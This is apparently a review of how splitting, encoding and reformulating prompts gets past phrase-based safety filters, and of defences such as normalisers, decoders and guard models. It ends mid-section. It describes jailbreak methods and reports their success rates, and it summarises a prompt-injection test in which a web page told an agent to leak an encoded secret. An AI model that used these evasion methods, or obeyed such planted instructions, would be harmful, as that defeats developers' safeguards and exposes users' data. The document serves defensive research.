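# Segmenting prompts to evade phrase-based safety filters in language models

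## Where safety filters sit and what they read

A safety filter is a program, separate from the language model, that checks the text passing between the model and a user and can stop it. Companies that offer language models to the public use these filters to catch requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm, as well as any answers the model starts to give. Some filters look for particular words or phrases. A user may get past this kind of filter by splitting a request into pieces or writing it in another form, provided the model can still work out the request. Researchers use the word jailbreak for any attempt to get an answer that a model's safeguards should prevent. Splitting and re-encoding both appear in the earliest academic work on jailbreaks.

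### The layers between a request and an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides safeguards into those inside the model and those around it. Developers build the first kind by using human feedback and examples of known attacks to train the model to decline harmful requests. Around the model, the company running it can inspect what users send, filter what the model writes, and monitor its intermediate reasoning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar safeguards for the company's Astra model, including trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection, which looks for abuse without making the user wait for a decision.

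In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the live part of this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the request. The inner filter checks the request, the language model (LLM) answers it, and the outer filter checks the answer. A jailbreak works only if both filters let the text through and the answer is harmful. Earlier evaluations mostly tested the model alone, which is one reason to read older success figures with care. Xin and colleagues found that nearly every technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter.

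The layers read different material. The model reads the whole request and has to understand it to answer, so it is well placed to recognise what the fragments mean together. Whether it then refuses depends on its training. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

An input filter checks the request before the model generates any output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which the input classifier reads the entire input, placed inside a template that describes the classification task. The classifier cannot see how the main model will interpret that input. If the main model is better at interpreting text, it may reassemble a request from fragments that the classifier failed to connect.

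At every step of the writing, Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Splitting the request does not hide an answer that the model then writes in plain language. But a filter that has only the answer may not be able to tell what the answer is about. Exchange classifiers solve this problem by judging the answer together with its request.

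Developers can also look inside the model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, which may show that it is complying even when its visible answer is in code. They also recommend probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They expect probes to be harder to bypass in many cases than filters that read only the text, because probes draw on the model's own processing of that text.

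### Lists, guard models and general models

The simplest filter is a list of blocked terms. Microsoft lets customers of its AI platform upload lists of up to 10,000 terms and apply them to requests or to answers. Each entry is either an exact string or a regular expression, a pattern that can cover several spellings. The platform returns an error if a request contains a listed term, and cuts off an answer where a match occurs. A filter that blocks "pizza", the example in Microsoft's documentation, matches the word regardless of the user's purpose and misses requests that describe pizza without naming it.

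Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a recent example with public weights. It comes in a small version for quick screening and a larger one for ambiguous cases, and it outputs a short label that names the policy at issue. Microsoft's standard content filter, which runs alongside any block list, is also a trained filter, and it passes both the request and the answer through a group of classification models. A guard model can generalise beyond the exact wording of its training examples, but how far it does so has to be tested, since a classifier may also learn that certain words were common in the harmful examples and rely on those. In that case it is still a phrase-based filter, meaning one whose decision depends on finding particular words or phrases, even though it learned them from training data rather than from a written list.

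The remaining option is to ask a general-purpose model to judge the text. Xin and colleagues tested such models, with no special training for the task, alongside trained guards such as Meta's Llama Guard. A general model can draw on its knowledge of odd formats, but it is expensive to run on every message. Sharma and colleagues began with prompted classifiers and moved to fine-tuned ones, partly because a specialised model can need much less computation and partly because further training can fix particular weaknesses.

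Filters can differ widely in how much of the same material they flag. Xin and colleagues' tests included attacks that recast requests as code-completion tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target model, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5% of these requests at the input, and Llama Guard flagged 56%.

Companies combine these filter types in production. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that reviews current screening practice, describes OpenAI's protection against biological misuse on the GPT-5 thinking models as a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade at Anthropic. In one version, a lighter first stage screened all traffic and sent roughly a tenth of it to a stronger classifier. This saves computation, but the stronger classifier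 never examines what the first one fails to flag. A request whose odd appearance gets it past the first stage therefore gets past both, at least until the model begins to answer and the system checks the exchange again.

### One phrase in several forms

Suppose a bakery's chatbot has a filter that blocks the phrase "lemon cake". If a customer asks for a lemon cake recipe, the filter catches the request. The table shows what would happen to the phrase under the relevant manipulations.

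| Manipulation | What changes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | "Lemon" and "cake", or parts of them, stand apart | All the letters, in readable pieces |
| Encoding | Other symbols, such as Morse code, replace the letters | The exact wording, for a reader who knows the code |
| Wrapper | Instructions around the request tell the model how to handle its format | The request itself |
| Formal framing | The request appears as a mathematical or logical problem | Possibly the phrase "lemon cake", whole or in part |
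| Full reformulation | New words, such as "a sponge flavoured with citrus", replace the old | The meaning, more or less |

Segmentation and encoding are surface disruptions that change the visible text but leave the original wording recoverable. A full reformulation replaces that wording entirely. The wrapper, meaning the text added around the phrase, is easy to overlook because it usually appears with another technique. For example, a user who sends a phrase in pieces usually has to add an instruction about the pieces, and that instruction may affect both the filter and the model.

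Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, parts of words or single characters, each with its own number. The tokenizer cuts the same text the same way every time, though other cuts are possible. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" with a space before it, which is normally one token but could also be cut into the space and "cat", or the space and three separate letters. Segmenting the visible text forces unusual cuts like these. For example, "lemon" with a stray space in the middle can no longer be a single token.

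Language models can keep most of their performance when text is split into tokens at random. Zheng and colleagues gave three models ordinary test questions, leaving the text unchanged but varying how it was split. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, the best of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% when the text was split into single characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The losses are larger when languages other than English are included. Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that random splits reduced performance by an average of 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B, 11.4% for Qwen3 8B and 23.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The losses were largest in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many parts.

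Both studies tested general ability rather than safety filters, but they make it plausible that a model can follow a request whose tokens look nothing like the usual ones. A list that searches for an exact string lacks this tolerance, and a small guard model may have less of it than the large model it protects.

### Three rates

Most of the evidence comes as three percentages that are easy to confuse. For example, a test might use 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones on matching topics. The filter stops 150 of the harmful requests. The model refuses 30 of the remaining 50 and answers 20, and a judge (a person or another model) labels those answers as harmful compliance.

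The block rate is the share of requests that the filter stops, here 150 of the 200 harmful requests, or 75%. The attack success rate is the share of all harmful requests that end in harmful compliance, here 20 of 200, or 10%. Dividing by the 50 requests that passed the filter would give 40%, which reflects the model's refusals but not the filter's effect. If the filter also stops 6 of the 200 harmless requests, its false-positive rate is 3%.

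An attack can pass a safety filter without producing a harmful answer, so a higher pass rate doesn't show that more harm results. In the code-completion attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, 76% of attempts passed OpenAI's moderation service at both the input and the output, but the judge counted only 38% as successful even with no filter present. In the other attempts, the model refused, misunderstood or wrote something useless.

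To measure false positives fairly, Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, so that a filter could not score well merely by reacting to the subject. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95% in automated tests, but they also raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is 3,800 additional refusals per million requests, most of them presumably of legitimate users. Cunningham and colleagues later brought the share of production traffic flagged down to 0.05%, or 500 per million. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

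### Mismatched generalisation and the question it leaves open

The standard explanation for why altered text can defeat safety training is mismatched generalisation, a term from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A model's general training covers far more material than its safety training. The model learns many languages, codes and formats from general training, but it learns to refuse mostly from requests in ordinary prose. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to decline it. *Jailbroken* also describes competing objectives, in which instructions pit the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, for every request in a curated set that the models' developers had used for safety testing.

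Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. A phrase list falls far short of parity when the model it protects understands Morse code.

Developers now train on altered requests. Sharma and colleagues, for example, added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques to their classifiers' training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many leading models resist most of the older methods, though people keep finding new ones. Protection varies between models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 combinations of known techniques against four leading models, looking for any that succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of an expert's 500 combinations, 231 met that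 threshold on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 385 met it on Grok 4.5.

Mismatched generalisation does not explain which feature of an altered request makes it succeed, and neither do existing categories of jailbreak. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families. It places the splitting of words under "Encoding & Obfuscation", but puts both mathematical reformulation and the splitting of a request into fragments for the model to recombine in a different family, which concerns overloading the model's attention. A request in mathematical notation will often combine broken phrases, a wrapper and a formal framing, and any of them could be responsible if it succeeds.

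So the question has three parts:

- What does breaking up the text do by itself, when the content stays the same?
- Does formal framing add anything once the text is already broken up?
- What happens under full reformulation, when the original wording is gone?

The right fix depends on why the filter fails. If it fails because the text is broken up, it can rejoin the text before checking it. If the mathematical framing has an effect of its own, restoring the phrases will solve only part of the problem, and the filter or the model will need training on harmful requests that look like mathematics. If the request has been fully reformulated, there is no phrase to restore, so the filter has to check the meaning of the request or the model's answer.

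## Matching listed phrases, and restoring the text before matching

A phrase list is the easiest filter to analyse because its rule is short enough to write down in full. We can see from the rule why splitting a phrase evades the filter and how each fix makes it flag harmless messages.

### The matching rule

The filter uses a list of phrases, P, and a normalising function, N, which converts text to a standard form. It blocks a text x if N(x) contains N(p) as an unbroken string for some phrase p in P. The filter has to normalise the phrases as well as the text. Otherwise, a filter that removed all the spaces from a message would then search it for "lemon cake", with a space, and never find it.

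In the simplest version, N changes nothing and the filter looks for literal matches. Suppose the bakery from the previous section lists "lemon cake" and a customer writes, "How do I bake a lemon cake?" The message contains the exact phrase, so the filter blocks it. If the customer writes "lem-on ca-ke" instead, the hyphens split the phrase and the message passes. Zheng and colleagues' tests with single characters suggest that the language model behind the filter doesn't need the phrase intact to understand it.

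There are too many broken spellings for the bakery to add them all to its list. A ten-character phrase has nine gaps, and each gap may or may not hold a hyphen, which gives 2⁹ = 512 spellings. With three possible separators instead of one, there are 4⁹ = 262,144. The lists that cloud companies offer typically hold 10,000 entries. Any useful repair therefore has to change the function N or loosen the definition of a match.

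### Three repairs and the messages they block by mistake

The first repair is to ignore separators. If N deletes everything except letters and digits, all 262,144 spellings become "lemoncake" and the filter catches them. But N also deletes the full stop and space in "Please bring one lemon. Cake tins are on the shelf", so the filter blocks that message too. Short entries cause more false matches than long ones. If the list contains the word "cake", the filter blocks "Monica keeps the shop open until six", because "Monica keeps" contains c-a-k-e without the space.

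Deleting characters in this way leaves any literal occurrence of the listed phrase intact, so the filter still blocks every message it blocked before and may block more. Its false-positive rate therefore stays the same or rises.

The bakery could instead allow gaps, for example by blocking any message in which "cake" follows "lemon" with up to five words in between. This catches a customer who puts other words between the two, but it also blocks "Do you have a lemon tart or a chocolate cake?" Allowing gaps between letters is worse. If those gaps could be any length, the filter would block "Let me know soon if you can make it", which contains the letters of "lemon cake" in order.

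The third repair is to list "lemon" and "cake" as separate words. The filter then matches them in any order and at any distance, but it also blocks anyone who asks for carrot cake. It still misses "lem-on" unless it also ignores separators. The bakery could require both words to appear somewhere in the message, which would allow requests for carrot cake but block a customer asking about lemon tart and chocolate cake.

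A related choice is whether a listed word may match inside a longer one. Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant*, a guide to Gemini Enterprise, describes both settings. If the banned phrase is "Hello", a simple string match blocks "Helloworld" and a word-boundary match allows it. For the bakery, a simple match on "cake" would block "pancakes", while a word-boundary match would allow it but also miss "lemoncake" typed without the space.

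All these repairs work only if the pieces stay in roughly the right place. A customer could write that the second word of the order is "cake" and the first is "lemon". Deleting separators wouldn't help, because "cake" would still come before "lemon". Listing single words would help until the customer described each word in pieces too. To restore the phrase, N would have to interpret the sentence and follow the customer's instruction, as the model routinely does.

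### Where phrase lists are in use

Several companies that sell access to language models include phrase lists among their safety controls. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the word filter in Amazon's Bedrock service, which looks for exact matches in both requests and answers. Customers can add up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, and can switch on a separate list of profanities that Amazon maintains. The suggested uses include blocking profanity and the names of competitors. A literal list may be good enough for these uses, since few users will bother to disguise a competitor's name.

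Microsoft describes its configurable content filters as sufficient for most moderation and presents its own lists as a supplement for terms specific to a customer's business. A new term can take about five minutes to take effect. A customer can write the gap rule described above as a pattern entry, but it produces the same false positives.

Some products normalise text slightly when matching. *Denied words*, a help page from the chatbot company Ingenious, describes a filter that ignores capitals and punctuation but doesn't match parts of words. In its example, an entry for "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography". Customers can choose to flag a match and let the text continue, which makes a false positive much less disruptive.

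Phrase lists also protect AI agents, which can run commands as well as answer questions. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a keyword blacklist in the web interface of Moonshot AI's Kimi service. If a message contains a listed term, such as the location of a sensitive system file, the interface reports that sending failed and the agent never receives the message. Wang and colleagues say the list provides some protection against obvious malicious commands. It would presumably also block an administrator's innocent question about the same file.

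China has written keyword lists into a national standard. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, covers generative AI services offered to the public and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text says that providers "shall" check what users enter, using keywords, classification models and other means. For models that run on a user's own device, it calls for reviewing the output with technologies such as keyword libraries, and for updating those libraries regularly when the device is online. A catalogue entry for the standard, *Cybersecurity technology*, lists it as recommended rather than mandatory.

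According to an annex of the standard marked "for reference", a keyword library should have at least 10,000 keywords, be updated at least once a week, and cover 17 risks. Eight of these are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, terrorism and pornography, and each should have at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, with at least 100 keywords each. These minimums add up to 2,500, so providers decide how to distribute the other 7,500. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier document from TC260, the committee responsible for cybersecurity standards, already had a section on the keyword library.

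The annex covers how to assess a service, and assessors can use keywords to spot-check training data and model output. The 10,000 figure therefore applies to a keyword list used for assessment, and the main text sets no size for the list that checks live requests. Under the annex, a model should also refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it ought to answer, including questions about China's political system, ethnicity and gender. A keyword filter would probably block harmless questions on these topics. As written, though, the test concerns refusals by the model, and a filter in front of the model could have a much higher false-positive rate.

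Weekly updates can add new slang and topics to a phrase list, but they do little against splitting, because each new phrase can be split in hundreds of thousands of ways.

### Normalising and decoding

A practical normaliser performs several steps in sequence, some of which remove distinctions such as that between capital and small letters. Google's programming interface for banned phrases has an option to ignore diacritics, the accents and other marks added to letters. This catches a user who adds accents to disguise a word. But if a bakery without a wine licence banned "rosé", the option would also block questions about rose biscuits.

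Decoding replaces encoded text with what it stands for, and the filter must first determine whether the text is encoded. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small, fast filter that converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, and classifies the request from that. Encoded harmful requests have embeddings much like those of harmless text, so the classifier can't detect them effectively without decoding. A preprocessor therefore scans for three patterns, one of which is a common encoding, and adds the decoded text before classification.

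The preprocessor looks for the encoding by checking whether short runs of characters belong to the encoding's alphabet, which also includes ordinary English letters. *Reflex-Guard* acknowledges that legitimate requests may contain the same patterns, so it leaves the decision to block to the classifier. A programmer who pastes encoded data into a chat should not be blocked if the decoded content is harmless.

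Unlike deleting characters, decoding can also destroy a match. If the filter decodes text that was never encoded, the result is nonsense and any listed phrase in it is lost. The order of the steps also matters, because some encodings treat capital and lowercase letters as different symbols. A normaliser that lowercases everything first will corrupt such text before decoding it.

A cautious filter checks the original message and every decoded version, and blocks the request if any of them matches a listed phrase. Each added check can produce more false positives. If the filter checks four versions of every message and each check wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages, the filter could block up to 2% of them.

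### A normalising guard meets forms it was not written for

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested a literal-match guard and a normalising guard on the same attempts to leak confidential data. The guards checked outgoing messages for a secret, rather than incoming prompts for harmful requests. An AI agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret. The page contained instructions to send the secret to an outside address, sometimes in an altered form. In the matching rule, P contained only the secret, and x was the outgoing message.

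The literal guard searched for the secret exactly as written. The normalising guard first removed separators and reversed several kinds of encoding. Rahman and Kim made 20 attempts with each form of the secret. The table gives the share of attempts that leaked the secret.

| Form of the secret | No guard | Literal match | Normalising guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Five altered forms the normaliser was written for | 60% | 60% | 0% |
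| The six forms above together | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Three altered forms it was not written for | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Literal matching reduced leaks from 56.7% to 50.0%, and all of that reduction came from attempts that sent the secret unaltered. The normalising guard stopped every leak in the first six forms, as expected, because Rahman and Kim had written it to reverse exactly those alterations. They call this result a tautology and added the last three forms because of it.

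The 33.3% for these held-out forms averages three very unequal results. One form, a simple letter-substitution cipher, leaked the secret in all 20 attempts, whichever guard was present. The other two never leaked it, even with no guard. In a separate test, GPT-4o couldn't write one of these two correctly. It could write the other when asked directly, but didn't do so under the wording on the page. The guard therefore had only one held-out form to stop, and it clearly failed to stop it, though this evidence comes from a single cipher and a single model.

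The conditions were also unusually favourable to phrase matching, because the guard was given the exact string to look for, whereas the designers of a filter for harmful requests have to anticipate what people will ask. The experiment also doesn't show how many false positives normalising would cause, because the secret was a distinctive made-up string that would hardly ever occur in an ordinary message. Rahman and Kim say that a fair test would need a secret made of everyday words.

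Their preferred solution is to let the agent send data only to approved addresses, which requires no reading of the content. The form of the secret then no longer matters, but the rule also blocks legitimate messages to other addresses. The solution doesn't apply to an ordinary harmful question, which has no destination to check.

### DecipherGuard

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a test on harmful requests and also counted false positives. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that wanted a filter it could run on its own computers, and added two parts to Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model.

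The first part is a decoder that tries three repairs in turn. It starts by trying to reverse one standard encoding. If that fails, it identifies the language and translates the request into English if it is in a particular language that is rare in filters' training data. Otherwise, it treats the request as a possible letter-shifting cipher, tries every shift, and keeps the version most like English. Llama Guard then classifies the restored text. The second part is brief extra training for Llama Guard, which adds about 4 million adjustable parameters to the model's 8 billion and took 58 minutes on two graphics cards.

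Yang and colleagues applied ten types of jailbreak to 1,879 harmful requests, producing 18,790 altered requests. Three types change the text itself, and the decoder is built to reverse these three. Five put the request in a wrapper, such as a role-play scenario, and two hide it in program code. The researchers used a tenth of the altered requests for the extra training, a tenth to check that training, and the rest for the test.

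DecipherGuard blocked 94.05% of the test requests. The three existing filters it was compared with blocked between 28.67% and 57.65%, and unmodified Llama Guard blocked the most of the three. The improvement was largest where the decoder applied. Llama Guard's block rate rose from 2.55% to 98.74% on the standard encoding, from 4.84% to 84.91% on the cipher, and from 32.73% to 76.33% on the translated requests.

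The false-positive rate on 2,000 harmless requests rose from 0.13% for Llama Guard to 1.12% for DecipherGuard (about 3 requests to about 22). Yang and colleagues also tested each part separately and gave each version a combined score, the square root of the product of the block rate and the share of harmless requests let through. The two approximate false-positive rates in the table are calculated from that score.

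| Version | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% | 0.13% |
| With the decoder | 76.23% | about 0.1% |
| With the extra training | 92.31% | about 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.12% |

On its own, the decoder raised the block rate by almost 19 points with no visible increase in false positives. After Llama Guard was trained, the decoder added less than two points, evidently because the trained model already blocked most of the encoded requests without decoding. Nearly all the additional false positives came with the training.

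DecipherGuard may have learned to read the encoded text, or it may only have learned to treat all text that looks like this as unsafe. It couldn't have learned the difference from its training data, which consisted entirely of jailbreaks labelled "unsafe". Decoding alone also doesn't explain the result on the standard encoding. DecipherGuard blocked 98.74% of those requests, while the original Llama Guard blocked only about 82% of the same requests in plain English. Perfect decoding would have raised the original model only to its plain-English rate.

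The false-positive test couldn't settle this either, because all 2,000 harmless requests were in plain English. Blocking every encoded message would not have raised the false-positive rate. Yang and colleagues say that harmless encoded or non-English messages could trigger the decoder, and they leave measuring that effect to later work. For a customer service chatbot whose users write in many languages, the effect could matter more than the 1.12%.

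The 94.05% was also measured on the same ten types of attack that the system was trained on. The same underlying requests appeared in both the training data and the test, altered in different ways. Yang and colleagues didn't test a version trained on nine types against the tenth, and they say performance on unseen kinds of disguise is unknown. The 0% that Rahman and Kim's normaliser achieved was likewise measured on forms it was designed to handle.

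### Whether a normaliser can go beyond its author's foresight

Suppose a user applies an alteration t to a listed phrase p. The filter still catches the phrase if N(p) occurs in N(t(p)), that is, if the altered phrase, once normalised, contains the normalised original. Whether this happens depends on what the normalisation N does, so the filter can catch alterations that the author of N did not foresee, even though both experiments seem to support the common argument that normalisation covers only the forms its author foresaw.

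A normaliser that keeps only letters and digits removes every separator, including symbols its author has never seen, whereas one that deletes hyphens and spaces removes only those two. Similarly, DecipherGuard's decoder tries every possible shift of its cipher, so a user gains nothing by choosing an unusual shift. A well-designed normaliser can handle whole families of alterations, so the argument is too strong if it refers to individual forms.

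It holds much better for families. Removing separators does nothing against a cipher, and reversing a cipher does nothing against translation. The filter's author has to think of each family, and people can keep inventing new ones as long as the model can follow them. The model's ability limits this only loosely. GPT-4o couldn't write the held-out form, but when Rahman and Kim asked it directly to encode the secret in six ways, it made no errors in five of them, and newer models can probably do more.

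Instead of restoring the text, a filter could look for signs of disguise. One filter in Yang and colleagues' comparison measures how unlike normal English a request is. It blocked 28.67% of the jailbreaks and 26.75% of the harmless requests, so it barely distinguished between them. Rahman and Kim had more success with a small general model asked to look for instructions to reveal, encode or send a secret. It flagged all 30 pages that used the held-out forms, because the pages gave those instructions in plain words, and it flagged none of the clean pages. But Rahman and Kim had told the model exactly what to look for, and they treat the result as an upper bound.

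### Decoders that learn

A language model can also restore the text. A developer prompts it to restate each request in plain language, and the filter then checks the restatement. The developer doesn't have to list the possible forms in advance, because the model can use whatever codes, languages and notations it learned in training. If the same model will also answer the request, it should in principle be able to restore any text it could interpret when answering.

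Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, built such a system for models that accept images as well as text. They tested it with eleven ways of encoding a request, five in text and six in images. They instructed the decoder to restate the request in a sentence or two and never to answer it, so that it wouldn't itself be used to get harmful answers. The decoder greatly reduced the success of eight or nine of the encodings when each was used alone.

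Because an attacker can choose among encodings, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded with at least one of the eleven. On the first of their two target models, 89% succeeded with no filter, 66% with the best guard model alone and 68% with the best combination of guard and decoder. On the second, the figures were 94%, 82% and 70%. The benefit of decoding was not statistically reliable by this measure.

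Part of the problem is that a learned decoder writes new text, which can lack what the filter needs to detect a harmful request. Guard models blocked 97.4% of the harmful requests in plain language, 43.4% of the same requests written as program code, and between 18% and 27% after the decoder had restated the coded versions. Restatement also worked less well than direct transcription for requests scattered across the cells of a grid in an image. A guard model blocked 84% of these requests when it received a transcription of the pieces, compared with 29% when it received the decoder's restatement.

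For requests in images, the transcriptions kept 79.6% of the original requests' content words, and the restatements kept 39.6%. A guard model can cope with some rewording, but a phrase list is much less tolerant. If a decoder turns a disguised "lemon cake" into "a citrus sponge", the list will miss it.

Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the loss by checking the text both before and after decoding, and blocking a request if either version looked unsafe. This reduced the share of requests that succeeded with at least one encoding to as little as 43% with the strongest guards. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests to between 83% and 91% with most guards. These harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, and the models refused many of them even with no filter, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Still, the extra check increased refusals for every combination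 of guard and model they tried.

A learned decoder also depends on its training data. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) tested how well models could restore harmless Korean sentences that had been disguised in spelling and form. On a 100-point scale of how closely the characters matched the original, three open models scored between 8 and 15 without examples, and GPT-4.1 scored 42. Providing five worked examples helped a little. Training on disguised sentences helped the open models most, but someone still has to anticipate which disguises to include in the training data.

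Running a second model on every request also takes time and money. *ReCAST* (2026), a system for classifying risky text messages, uses a second, larger model only during training. The larger model marks where each training message is disguised, names the kind of disguise and writes out the restored text. A small classifier learns to reproduce these annotations along with the risk label, and later learns to give the label alone. In use, it reads the disguised message and returns only the label. This takes less time and money than decoding every message, but it leaves no restored text for a phrase list to search or a person to inspect, so finding out what the classifier responds to requires testing it.

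## Trained filters that still depend on particular words

Guard models can learn to rely on particular words because training only teaches them to reproduce the labels on their examples. If a model can get most of the labels right by detecting words that are common in the harmful examples, it may learn little else. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

### How a word becomes a shortcut

Developers often use language models to write training examples, and these examples tend to follow patterns. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found one such pattern in the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model. The safe examples are typically questions, and the harmful ones are typically commands. As a result, "What", "How" and the question mark go with the safe label, and "Write", "Create" and "Generate" go with the harmful one, though none of them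 has anything to do with harm.

The researchers found such words with a measure called local mutual information (LMI), which scores how strongly a word w goes with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the share of examples that contain the word and have the label, p(y) is the share of all examples with the label, and p(y | w) is the share with the label among examples containing the word. The logarithm is positive if the word makes the label more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Multiplying by p(w, y) gives common words more weight.

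Suppose the bakery trains a filter on ten messages to stop its chatbot from giving away recipes. Five are requests for a recipe, labeled "block", and five are ordinary questions and orders, labeled "allow". The scores below use natural logarithms.

| Word | "Block" messages containing it | "Allow" messages containing it | LMI with "block" |
|---|---|---|---|
| write | 4 | 1 | 0.4 × log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.19 |
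| secret | 2 | 0 | 0.2 × log(1 / 0.5) = 0.14 |
| cake | 3 | 3 | 0.3 × log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 |
| how | 1 | 4 | 0.1 × log(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.09 |

"Secret" is a more reliable sign, since it never appears in an "allow" message, but "write" scores higher because it is more common. A filter that blocked every message containing "write" would get eight of the ten labels right. In use, it would block "Please write 'Happy birthday' on the cake" and allow "How do you make your lemon cake?"

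LMI describes the training data, so a high score shows only that a shortcut is available. The model has to be tested to find out whether it uses that shortcut.

### Testing the words on guard models

Tasawong and colleagues ran two such tests on WildGuard and on NemoGuard, a guard model from Nvidia. For the first, they took the 100 words most associated with the harmful label and combined between 1 and 100 of them at random. Unrelated words don't form a request, so they counted every block as a mistake. Both guards generally made more mistakes as the number of words grew, and more than they made with random words. The words evidently affect the guards even without a sentence around them. Still, the researchers' example includes "controversial" and "target", and it would not be absurd for a guard to treat dozens of such words together as a sign of harm.

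In the second, more worrying test, the researchers appended words associated with the safe label to 683 harmful prompts, leaving the original requests whole. NemoGuard wrongly accepted 135 of the prompts (about 20%) and WildGuard accepted 20 (about 3%). Judging by their ordinary scores on the same benchmark, they would have accepted roughly 40 and 5 without the extra words, so the additions had a large effect on NemoGuard and a small one on WildGuard.

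The study also compared six guards on six public benchmarks: WildGuardTest, OR-Bench, OpenAI's moderation dataset, ToxicChat, XSTest and JailbreakBench. The table gives each guard's average recall (the share of harmful prompts it blocked) and average precision (the share of blocked prompts that were harmful).

| Guard | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 66.2% | 73.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.1% | 82.9% |
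| Aegis-Permissive 7B | 79.8% | 70.7% |
| Aegis-Defensive 7B | 90.1% | 61.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 86.3% | 74.7% |

These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest but 39.9% on OR-Bench. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the gap to vocabulary. Words associated with the safe label make up 33.0% of the average safe prompt in WildGuard's training data, compared with 29.4% in XSTest and 14.6% in OR-Bench.

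This part of the evidence is weaker because precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains. WildGuard also reached 92.6% precision on WildGuardTest, where the safe prompts have nearly as few of these words (17.5%) as in OR-Bench. Its results on XSTest's harmful prompts are even harder to explain by vocabulary, because those prompts contain far more words associated with the safe label (36.2%) than with the harmful one (13.5%). A filter that merely counted these words would have let most of the prompts through, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

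### What happens when the shortcut is removed

Tasawong and colleagues then tried to subtract the effect of the words from WildGuard's decisions. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and ran the guard on the result. The score for the shuffled prompt estimates how much the vocabulary contributes on its own. The corrected score is

f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

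where f(X) is the guard's original score for prompt X, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are associated with the label in question.

At full strength, correcting for words associated with harm raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, WildGuard would miss 137 instead of 64. A weaker correction, with α at 0.2, lowered recall by only 0.6 points but raised precision by only 1.2 points. Correcting for words associated with safety instead raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%.

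The trade-off arises because a shortcut is often right. Harmful prompts contain some words more often than harmless ones, so a guard that ignores those words avoids some mistakes but also loses some correct decisions. The correction also doesn't help the guard understand a prompt, and Tasawong and colleagues recommend better training data and training methods instead.

### Probes and sentence patterns

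Probes read the model's internal activations rather than the text itself, so we might expect them to avoid this problem. *The Illusion of Intent* tested this by removing the most telling words from prompts. It measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

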